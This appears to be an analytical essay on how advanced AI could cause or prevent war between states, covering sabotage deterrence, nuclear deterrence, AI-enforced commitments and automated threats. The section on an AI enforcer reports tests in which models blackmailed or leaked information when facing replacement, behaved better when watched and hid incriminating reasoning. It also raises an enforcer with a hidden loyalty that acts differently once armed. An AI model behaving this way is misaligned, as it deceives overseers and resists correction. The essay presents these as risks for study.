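In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates probabilities for the steps of a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China has to decide how to respond. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected this, would take action that delayed American development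 by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of this would happen.

That is Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats or attacks slow AI, not the chance of war. His figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down. Even that outcome might not mean war, because the actions he considers range from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs to missile strikes and nuclear weapons. The numbers are one researcher's judgment, and he treats the three steps as largely independent. The steps may not be independent, since China would be less willing to act if it expected the United States to fight back.

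### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could use this danger to restrain each other. Their proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the prospect of sabotage might deter the state from trying.

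Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is realistic because AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage would come before the feared attack, and it could work even if the victim never learned who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with mild sabotage, make clear what would provoke something worse, and eventually agree on inspections. They consider fully automated AI research the clearest example of something worth stopping.

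Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because B loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or A sabotages it. Suppose the project is worth 1 to B and A has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. Carrying on is then worth 0.2 to B, and stopping is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that B would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. This is a good argument that sabotage can slow a project. To deter B from starting, however, A would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project or offer something in return for stopping, such as an equal limit on its own AI. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept such a limit.

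A would also have to know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the scheme depends on rivals being able to detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Abecassis argues that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time needed at months to years, and that states could set earlier limits if progress turned out to be faster.

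Poor intelligence could also lead A to sabotage a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but argue that the race itself would create the same danger without their proposal. That seems only partly right, because if governments came to regard sabotage of AI projects as normal, they might do it on weaker evidence than they would require for other attacks on a nuclear power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

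### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose 1995 article explained how shifts of power cause war, doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states nearly this much. In the 2025 RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons transformed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made the United States many times richer, North Korea could still retaliate.

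To escape this threat, a state would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Suppose B has 300 nuclear weapons, and A's AI-guided attack has an independent 0.99 chance of destroying each one. On average, three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 5 percent. In practice, A would not know these odds. Fearon points out that such an attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it realistically. A perfect missile shield would not make A safe either, because B could smuggle small bombs into A's cities or send them into A's ports on underwater drones.

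Fearon compares conventional war between major powers to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if it is much weaker. A state fighting for its survival would normally care more than one trying to conquer it, so even a large lead in AI might not get B to surrender.

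He also has doubts about conventional war. AI would probably improve surveillance and targeting, which he thinks would favour the defender, because attacking troops have to expose themselves to take ground. If both sides could hack each other's military systems, neither would be confident that a complicated operation would work, and both might be more cautious. Designs for better weapons also have to pass through factories, training and military bureaucracies before they make a difference in battle.

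Hendrycks and Khoja rely less on any particular weapon. They think a state with sole access to superintelligence could keep producing new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might eventually undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon accepts that he would have no counterargument if AI could, for example, control the minds of foreign leaders. But he thinks we can't have a useful discussion about policy if we assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow.

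The case for nuclear deterrence seems strong when a state's survival is at stake, but it is weaker for the disputed province. In the two-period example, A attacks if its chance of winning will drop from 0.8 to below 0.6, and AI could cause such a drop in a fight over one province while leaving both countries' cities as vulnerable as before. Fearon acknowledges that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also mentions a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan that would use better targeting to disable American forces early. The risk of nuclear escalation would make any such war more costly, but it would not keep the local military balance from shifting.

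Even unfounded doubts about nuclear deterrence could cause trouble, because a government that feared AI was making its nuclear weapons vulnerable might build more of them or make them easier to launch quickly. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. It also argues that if AI does threaten deterrence, states will take serious risks to preserve it, and everyone will be in danger whoever wins.

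### What rivals would see and believe

A state will attack early only if it expects to fall far behind, and it may be hard to tell who is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja cite an estimate by Delaney and Peter Wildeford that American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. If that gap stays small, China can hope to catch up or copy American models, and has much less reason to attack. But a shortage of computing power could leave China behind even if it stole the best models.

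The speed of progress affects the size of the lead and the time available to respond. Delaney notes that China might not notice a very fast takeoff until it was too late, while a slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. The danger is greatest in between, when progress takes months or years. Experts disagree about when this might begin. In the RAND collection, Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, does not expect AI that can improve itself before the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to make full use of it.

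The two governments describe the competition differently. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, called *Winning the Race*, presents AI as a race for global dominance. That month, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately expect, and a government that was behind would have good reason to favour cooperation. But Delaney also reports that scepticism that today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach it first and then use the technology more effectively itself. China might also doubt that Washington could control a powerful AI system built by a private company.

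Mueller mainly argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Suppose A's chance of winning will actually fall from 0.8 to 0.7, a small enough drop to keep the peace. If A's leaders believe it will fall to 0.5, they will attack. So even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, a government that believes otherwise might still start a war.

There is some evidence that beliefs have this effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the arrival of highly capable AI. Participants who thought the first country to develop it would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences. But the need to bypass those procedures is worrying,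 because they give officials time to discover that a fear is mistaken.

Telling leaders how powerful AI might become could therefore make war more likely, even if the warning is accurate. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees this as a dilemma for people who advise governments, since keeping leaders uninformed isn't safe either. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating AI's military potential when its rival already feels insecure. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by making ambitious claims.

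### Whether the leader's promises would be worthless

B could promise not to use its lead against A, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the usual penalties for breaking a promise, such as other states ending trade or military cooperation. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, although one possibility is an AI system that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments.

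A may not need to rely entirely on B's word, however, because B might have little to gain from attacking. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that would let the United States defeat China from one that would let it do so while losing almost nothing. With only the first, the United States might still lose trade with China, divert resources from its own rapid growth, or lose cities to nuclear weapons that it had failed to destroy. If B would gain 0.3 from conquering A but lose 0.5 in the process, A can believe a promise of peace without trusting B. These losses protect A less against smaller demands, since B could use its advantage to ask for better terms without conquering A.

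### Whether an early attack would be worth the risk

A state that fears falling behind will attack early only if it also believes that attacking would help. Suppose A could try to sabotage B's AI project instead of starting a war. In the two-period example, a fall in A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces its share of the province tomorrow by 0.30. If sabotage has an even chance of preventing this, it is worth 0.15 of a province to A. But if A would lose the equivalent of 5 provinces in a nuclear war, sabotage is not worth attempting when the risk of causing one exceeds 3 percent.

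If A thinks losing the race would be as bad as nuclear war, the same calculation justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Leaders' beliefs about decisive strategic advantage therefore affect how much risk they will accept as well as how much they fear falling behind. Mueller gives Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an example of a desperate state choosing a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly.

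Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that preventive war was unlikely in absolute terms. The main factors, according to quotations in Clark's newsletter, are the size and nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last may matter a great deal, because a government that expects to fight eventually has less to lose by fighting now.

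Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The two-period model suggests a reason. When A's chance of winning a war today is 0.95, it attacks if it expects that chance to fall below 0.90. When its chance today is only 0.5, B can always prevent an attack over the two periods by conceding the whole province today. With more periods, a weaker state may also have reason to attack, but the shift has to be larger. So a country that has just won the AI race might be more dangerous than one that is losing it, particularly if AI has reduced an attacker's losses.

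An attack is also less tempting if the target can recover quickly. Mueller suggests dispersing AI facilities, strengthening their defences and getting better at identifying saboteurs. The size and variety of America's AI industry already make it hard to cripple. Mueller and David Frelinger develop the idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), where they recommend that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course the race takes.

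This advice conflicts with the plan for deterrence by sabotage, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. If B protects its data centres, A's sabotage is less likely to succeed, but A also loses a limited way of slowing B down and may decide that its only options are a larger attack or none. Hendrycks and Khoja also think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

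## Using AI to make promises and threats binding

A credible commitment is a pledge that others believe a state will keep. In the two-period example, A attacked because B could not credibly promise to hand over 0.8 of the province tomorrow.

B could try to convince A that it would not want to exploit its new strength. Or it could make breaking the pledge impossible, or ensure that doing so would leave B much worse off. Evidence about B's intentions can prevent a war only if those intentions are good and stay good. If B would gain by breaking its word, better information about B would confirm A's fears.

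AI governance researchers L. C. R. Patell and Oliver Guest consider both approaches in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war by a rival would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won. Companies are building the most advanced American systems, but rivals may not see much difference between these companies and the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

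### What a promise has to cost

A costly signal is an action that convinces others of a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would lose too much by taking it. Patell and Guest adopt four types from the political scientist Kai Quek. The types differ in when the state bears the loss and whether the loss depends on what the state does later.

| Signal | If the state keeps its promise | If it breaks its promise | Example |
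|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Pays now | Pays now | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Pays later | Pays later | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Tying hands | Pays nothing | Pays later | Staking its reputation in public |
| Reducible cost | Pays now, recovers some or all of it | Pays now, recovers nothing | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

Sunk costs can show resolve. A state that values a territory highly will spend more to keep it than a state that is bluffing, so an expensive enough mobilisation can distinguish the two. Sunk costs are much less effective at showing restraint. Suppose B will soon have a decisive advantage over A. Peace is worth 0 to both states, and each would lose 2 in a preventive war now. If B later uses its advantage to conquer A, A loses 10. An aggressive B would gain 5 from the conquest, and a restrained B would gain nothing.

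A restrained B would pay up to 2 to avoid the preventive war. An aggressive B would pay up to 7, because it would avoid the same loss of 2 and also get the chance to gain 5. An aggressive B would therefore match any payment a restrained B was willing to make, so A would learn nothing from seeing B pay. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because how much B loses depends on what it does later. If B faced a penalty of 6 for conquering A, even an aggressive B would leave A alone. A would no longer need to know whether B was aggressive, though it still could not tell, since both kinds of state would accept the penalty to avoid a war now.

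A penalty that large is hard to find. Governments usually bind themselves by making promises in public, so that leaders who break them lose support at home and trust abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it, and other governments would have little leverage left by then. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because leaders might prefer prosperity and a good reputation to ruling a hostile world, but they doubt it would be enough on its own.

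### When power and leaders change

AI could also weaken the deterrent effect of a penalty that looks large today. If AI makes B ten times richer, a fixed payment of 6 will matter to it about as much as 0.6 does now, while conquest may have become more valuable. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter B in a future that neither state can predict well.

Changes of leadership also weaken promises. Suppose A is certain that B's present leaders are restrained, but B faces no penalty large enough to stop an aggressive successor. A would lose 2 by fighting a preventive war and 10 by being conquered, so it attacks if it thinks the chance that B's leadership will turn aggressive is above 0.2. An election or a suspicion that power will corrupt the present leaders could create that much doubt. A large enough penalty would restrain successors too, unless they valued conquest more than A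 had expected.

Patell and Guest suggest laws and procedures that would make it harder for a government to act on a change of mind. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and the Defense Department could stop withholding details of its most secret AI weapons programmes from most members of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. Any such law would need careful wording. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and end on the first day. New rules for AI weapons might also lead rivals to conclude that such weapons were close.

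These measures are weak, but B may need to reassure A only a little to prevent a war. Suppose A sees a 0.5 chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 0.6 chance that B will get it if it is possible, and a 0.8 chance that B would then use it for conquest. The overall chance of conquest is 0.24, which is high enough for A to attack. If B's promises reduce the last figure from 0.8 to 0.6, the overall chance falls to 0.18, which is low enough for A to hold back. The promises also need to last only until A catches up or the two states find a more durable arrangement. This is the best argument for the approach, and it depends on A having doubts about what AI can do. If A were sure that B would gain a decisive advantage, the chance of conquest would still be 0.6 after the same promises.

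### Rules built into AI systems

A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes a feared future action very hard or impossible, rather than just less attractive. B could try to guarantee that its AI systems lack the abilities needed for conquest, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Or it could build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them for conquest, whoever gives the order.

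Patell and Guest suggest getting such refusals by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave and which they then train it to follow. Even a rule that the government could circumvent would give rivals some evidence of American intentions, and a public procedure for changing the rule would give them some warning.

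Making the rule a guarantee would be much harder. Users often get AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train the refusals away. A would have to check B's known systems and be confident that B had no secret ones. Even a system that followed the rule could invent a material or an engine for peaceful purposes that B's engineers then used in a weapon. A rule broad enough to prevent this would block a lot of useful research.

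Limits built into hardware might be harder to remove than limits learned in training. Researchers have proposed chips that would enforce agreed restrictions on the AI systems running on them, but the designers think the chips could take several years to develop. Peaceful inventions with military uses would also be a problem for this approach.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that two states negotiate a rule for their AI agents. Each state's agents would carry out its instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for clauses that might apply, work out how a lawyer could reasonably read them, and estimate how likely its plan was to breach them. If the risk exceeded a limit set in the treaty, the agent would refuse and look for a lawful alternative.

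The proposal responds to the risk that ordinary AI agents could make promises less credible than they are now. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without being asked, because it judged that its government would benefit. The other side could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach and would probably assume that someone had. Human officials, by contrast, sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people cheated more when they could delegate a task to a machine, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

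AI systems already have some of the legal skill the proposal requires. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. The arguments received average to superior scores, a few nearly perfect, although judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. More troublingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but, when pressed about their answers, turned out to have used a general literature search instead.

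A and B might accept this if both sides had tested the agents thoroughly and the answers were consistently right. But AI systems tend to tell users what they want to hear, so each state's agents might favour readings of the treaty that suited it. A body of judges could settle such disputes, as Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest, though perhaps not before an agent had acted. B could also give a forbidden task to human soldiers, or to AI agents in a department that the treaty did not cover. The proposal would therefore restrain a state more as AI took over more of its military and government work.

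### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three further mechanisms that they consider speculative. In an escrow arrangement, B would leave something valuable with a third party and lose it if it attacked A. This is a reducible cost, and B could in principle deposit enough to outweigh the gains from conquest.

But if B got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack the next day. A deposit of AI chips might avoid this problem. B could keep its chips permanently in another country and use them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them if B attacked. B might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to defeat A and capture the chips at the same time. The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because a sum that is large today could be worth little to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest mention historical artefacts,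 which AI would not make more plentiful, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover them.

Patell and Guest take the idea of active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, from the engineer Eric Drexler. Nuclear powers already fit some weapons with electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but those locks restrain individual officers, not the government. A shield would have to detect whether an attack had really happened. B could try to fake an attack to trigger its own shields and strike first, while A could try to keep B's shields from detecting a real one. Each side would also have a reason to propose firing conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

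A simpler restriction might be more reliable. A missile that shuts down on entering A's airspace only needs data on its own location. But shields of any kind would reassure A only if they made up most of B's arsenal, and B would then have few ways to retaliate on A's territory, which many governments would see as giving up deterrence.

With automatic degradation, B could still attack but would lose something important. A system might, for example, cut the power to B's main military data centres if it detected a first strike by B. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar design. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

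The danger is a false alarm. If the system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one over ten years would be almost 10 percent, and A could try to cause one. An override would make the system safer, but B could use it to escape the penalty. B could also train new AI systems that the penalty did not cover. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they do not claim that it should.

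### An enforcer with weapons

All these mechanisms leave at least one state with weapons it could use against the other. *Freeing Thucydides* imagines both states handing their weapons to a mutually trusted AI system that follows fixed rules. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one.

Within a country, people can make contracts with strangers because the state punishes anyone who breaks a contract. States have sometimes created a similar authority over themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of armed force. Rival great powers have never done this, partly because none of them would trust the people in charge. They might find it easier to trust an AI system with fixed rules.

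In the two-period example, such an enforcer would prevent the war by guaranteeing A its 0.8 of the province tomorrow, however strong B's economy had become. A would then have no reason to attack today. The enforcer would also solve the problem Powell found with drawing lots for a province that the states could not divide, because the loser would no longer have an army to resist the result.

The argument has three premises:

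1. AI systems can work out the deal and carry it out.
2. Leaders trust those systems.
3. The deal is better for each side than what it could expect otherwise.

The risk of sabotage is a serious objection to the first premise. If A's and B's AI systems jointly train the enforcer, either system could give it a hidden loyalty that inspection might miss. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges this risk but argues that the states need only enough confidence to make the deal worthwhile, and that very capable AI systems would have ways of checking one another that people lack.

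The more a state hands over to the enforcer, the more confident it must be that the enforcer hasn't been sabotaged. Suppose A would get 0.62 of the province under the deal and 0.50 from war. If a sabotaged enforcer would cost A only the province, A should accept up to a 19 percent risk of sabotage. But A would be handing over its entire army, and a hostile enforcer could take the whole country. If A values that loss at 5 provinces, it should accept only about a 2 percent risk.

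According to the post, having no deal may also be terrible. If A thinks that without a deal B has an even chance of conquering it, and that A would get 0.50 if B did not, then A should accept a deal with a risk of sabotage of up to 51 percent. A desperate government might therefore reasonably give its weapons to a system that was more likely than not to betray it.

The post predicts that leaders will already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, and that the same systems will negotiate the deal, explain it and perhaps enforce it. Their trust in these systems would make leaders more willing to agree, but they would have no independent way to check the advice. A hidden fault in the system that A relied on might affect all three tasks.

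Such faults are a realistic worry. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe tests in which leading AI models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their goals, often despite direct instructions not to. Models can also behave better when they recognise that someone is evaluating them. When researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, the models learned to leave the incriminating thoughts out. In February 2026, Patell and Guest wrote that getting AI systems to reliably refuse certain requests was still an unsolved technical problem. An enforcer might therefore pass every test that A and B could devise and behave differently once it had the weapons, and nobody could safely give it the weapons to find out.

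Keeping the enforcer reliable over time would also be difficult. If it never changed, new technology might eventually let a state defeat it. If it could improve itself or train a replacement, A and B would have to trust that the new version would keep the same rules. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to help build only successors with the same guarantee. They warn that this would be extremely difficult and would stop people from changing an AI system's goals, which they may need to do for safety when they discover a mistake.

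The third premise may fail when one state expects to win. If B is months away from a decisive advantage, it may prefer to wait and take everything. *Freeing Thucydides* answers that B's rivals would press it to negotiate, or threaten it, while they still could. A reader of the post objected that rising stakes might make the uncertainty intolerable and lead to war. The state that disarmed first would also be vulnerable during the handover. The post suggests starting with small agreements and extending them, which should help if each step changes the military balance only slightly.

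Even a deal that worked perfectly might be bad for most people. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that the settlement would serve whoever held power when the states made it. If the AI systems were loyal to the leaders and not to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everyone else's wealth and make the arrangement permanent. Dictatorships usually face threats from foreign enemies, rebellious soldiers or the death of the dictator. An enforcer that controlled all the weapons and never died could remove much of that danger, so a deal that kept the peace between governments would also protect those governments from their own citizens.

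The enforcer is the only one of these proposals that would fully solve the commitment problem, but it requires more trust in AI than anyone can currently justify. An AI system that controlled one narrow task, such as releasing money from a shared account, would be a more sensible start. A hidden fault in such a system would do far less harm, though the system would also be less effective at preventing war.

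### Threats that nobody can call off

States could use the same technology to make threats. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Patell and Guest quote, argued that a state may have to limit its own freedom before it can limit its opponent's. His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

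Suppose A programs an AI system to attack unless A gets at least 0.70 of the province. B would rather concede 0.70 than fight, because it would keep 0.30 and war is worth only 0.25 to it. B could program its own system to attack unless B keeps at least 0.40. If neither automates its demand, they split the difference.

| | B stays flexible | B automates its demand |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.40 |
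| **A automates its demand** | A gets 0.70, B gets 0.30 | War, worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B |

Each state does best by automating its demand while the other stays flexible. If both automate, their demands add up to 1.10 provinces and they fight, even though both would prefer any of the other three results. If they choose without seeing each other's choice, one stable outcome has A automating half the time and B a third of the time, so war breaks out one time in six. The ability to make a binding demand creates this risk by itself, since neither state is hiding its strength or costs and neither is growing stronger.

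Promises not to attack do not have this problem, because A and B can both keep them at once. A treaty could therefore let states automate such promises but not demands. But the equipment for both might look the same from outside, and a state could describe its demand as a condition for defending itself. A state that can bind itself may face new pressure, since a rival could insist on commitments it could not have made before.

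An automated threat works only if the other side knows about it in time. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recalls the scene in the film *Dr. Strangelove* in which the president's science adviser tells the Soviet ambassador that a secret doomsday machine is pointless. A state that could prove it had automated its demand would want to do so before its rival did. Better proof would therefore reduce the risk that both states accidentally commit themselves, but would also encourage a race to commit first.

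The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the country's leaders, it was designed to treat them as dead and pass launch authority to a bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, three officers there were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles.

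Perimeter therefore left the final step to people. It also served as a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a rival could avoid retaliation by not attacking. An automated threat in support of a conquest would be far more dangerous, because the other side might already have promised to resist.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested that kind of threat in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically.

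The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. Some read about the automated threat, and others read that Putin would decide. The first group's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied it was 12.3 percentage points higher on average. About 20 percent of that group strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. The first group also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by over 13 points.

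In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and removed a sentence that said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was too small to distinguish from chance. In October 2024 the researchers tested both versions on 117 members of Parliament. The members were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimate when a machine was in control, or that they thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

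The results give some reason to fear that a government would be tempted to automate such threats, but they are weaker evidence that the threats would succeed. Nobody in the experiments faced the consequences of the decision, and the scenario said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Even with that confirmation, between 42 and 47 percent of people in the first experiment supported defying Russia. In a real crisis, Russia would have to prove the system was on, and NATO might suspect that Putin had kept a way to turn it off. If NATO then defied Russia, an automated threat would leave Russia no chance to reconsider.

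Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, propose a safer use of automation, in which a state binds itself in advance only to how it will signal its resolve and stays free to decide whether to fight. They point out that a state that ties its hands by committing to fight can be forced into a war it would rather avoid, because no threat will deter some attackers.

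Suppose B does not yet know how much it will care about a border town in some future crisis. Normally, if looking resolute would be worth 0.10 to a bluffing B, a military exercise that cost less than 0.10 would not show that B was willing to fight. But B could pass a law, or set up an automated system, that orders an exercise only when B turns out to care enough to fight. A could then take even an exercise that cost 0.01 as proof of resolve, because B could not order one as a bluff. Sawada and colleagues find that when states cannot make the penalty for backing down large enough to rule out bluffing, this arrangement leaves the defender better off and makes war less likely than tying hands does.

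Governments already have parts of such a system. The American DEFCON scale of military readiness links levels of threat to visible and expensive preparations. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert McNamara said that the Soviet Union would immediately notice any reduction in the alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An AI version would have to measure leaders' resolve, which they may not know themselves. Once a crisis began, they would also be strongly tempted to feed the system false information. A would believe the cheap exercise only if it was confident that B's leaders could not deceive the system.

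## How AI could speed up or worsen a crisis

Even if there is a deal that states A and B both prefer to war, they may fail to reach it in a crisis over the province because events move too fast or somebody makes a mistake. AI could make this failure more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide, acting without them or giving them bad advice. It could also warn leaders earlier and help them understand what their rival is doing.

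### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation, a move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict, is deliberate when a state knows it is crossing a line that its rival cares about. Germany escalated deliberately in February 1917, when it resumed sinking merchant ships without warning. Its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war but hoped to defeat Britain first.

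Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but misjudges how its rival will see the action. The Korean War escalated this way in 1950, when American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border and China attacked them. The Americans had not expected China to intervene.

Escalation is accidental when leaders did not intend the action that caused it. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigation error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

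Deliberate escalation can be part of bargaining, as when A moves troops to prove its resolve. Inadvertent escalation usually happens because one state doesn't know something the other does, as when the United States didn't know what China would fight over. An accident isn't part of bargaining, because neither government has turned down a deal. But it leads to a bargaining problem, because B has to decide whether to believe A when A says it made a mistake.

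### False alarms and the time to check them

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

The danger of a false alarm depends on how much a state would lose by waiting. Suppose A holds 0.62 of the province, and its chance of winning a war is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. If A's losses from fighting are equivalent to 0.10 of the province, attacking first is worth 0.60 to A and being attacked is worth 0.40. If A thinks B is about to attack with probability q, waiting is worth 0.62 − 0.22q. A therefore attacks if q is above about 9 percent.

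Suppose B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking on any given day. A has an AI warning system that never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm is therefore as likely to be false as true. A second system, which uses different sensors, is right 99 percent of the time but takes ten minutes to report.

| What A has learned | Chance that B is attacking | A's better choice |
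|---|---|---|
| Alarm, with no time for the second report | 50% | Attack |
| Alarm, but the second system finds nothing | 1% | Wait |
| Alarm, and the second system confirms it | 99% | Attack |

Those ten minutes would prevent nearly all the wars that false alarms would otherwise cause. The alarm gives A a false belief about B, but that belief leads to war only because A would do much worse if B struck first. B could call to say that it isn't attacking, but an attacker would say the same. A false alarm therefore creates a bargaining failure, unless a machine responds to it without human approval, in which case no bargaining takes place.

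AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide how to respond to an attack. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to reach state A, analysts need 12 minutes to identify it, and A's forces need 5 minutes to carry out an order. A's leaders then have 13 minutes to decide. If AI identifies the missile in 2 minutes, they have 23. But if state B uses AI to plan an attack that arrives in 15 minutes, A's leaders have only 8, even with the faster analysis.

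Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgment. American, Chinese and Russian forces are racing to add AI to their conventional and nuclear command systems, and the Pentagon says the aim is a "decision advantage". This is a reason to doubt that governments will use the time AI saves them to think. If one state uses it to act sooner, its rival has less time to respond and will probably speed up too.

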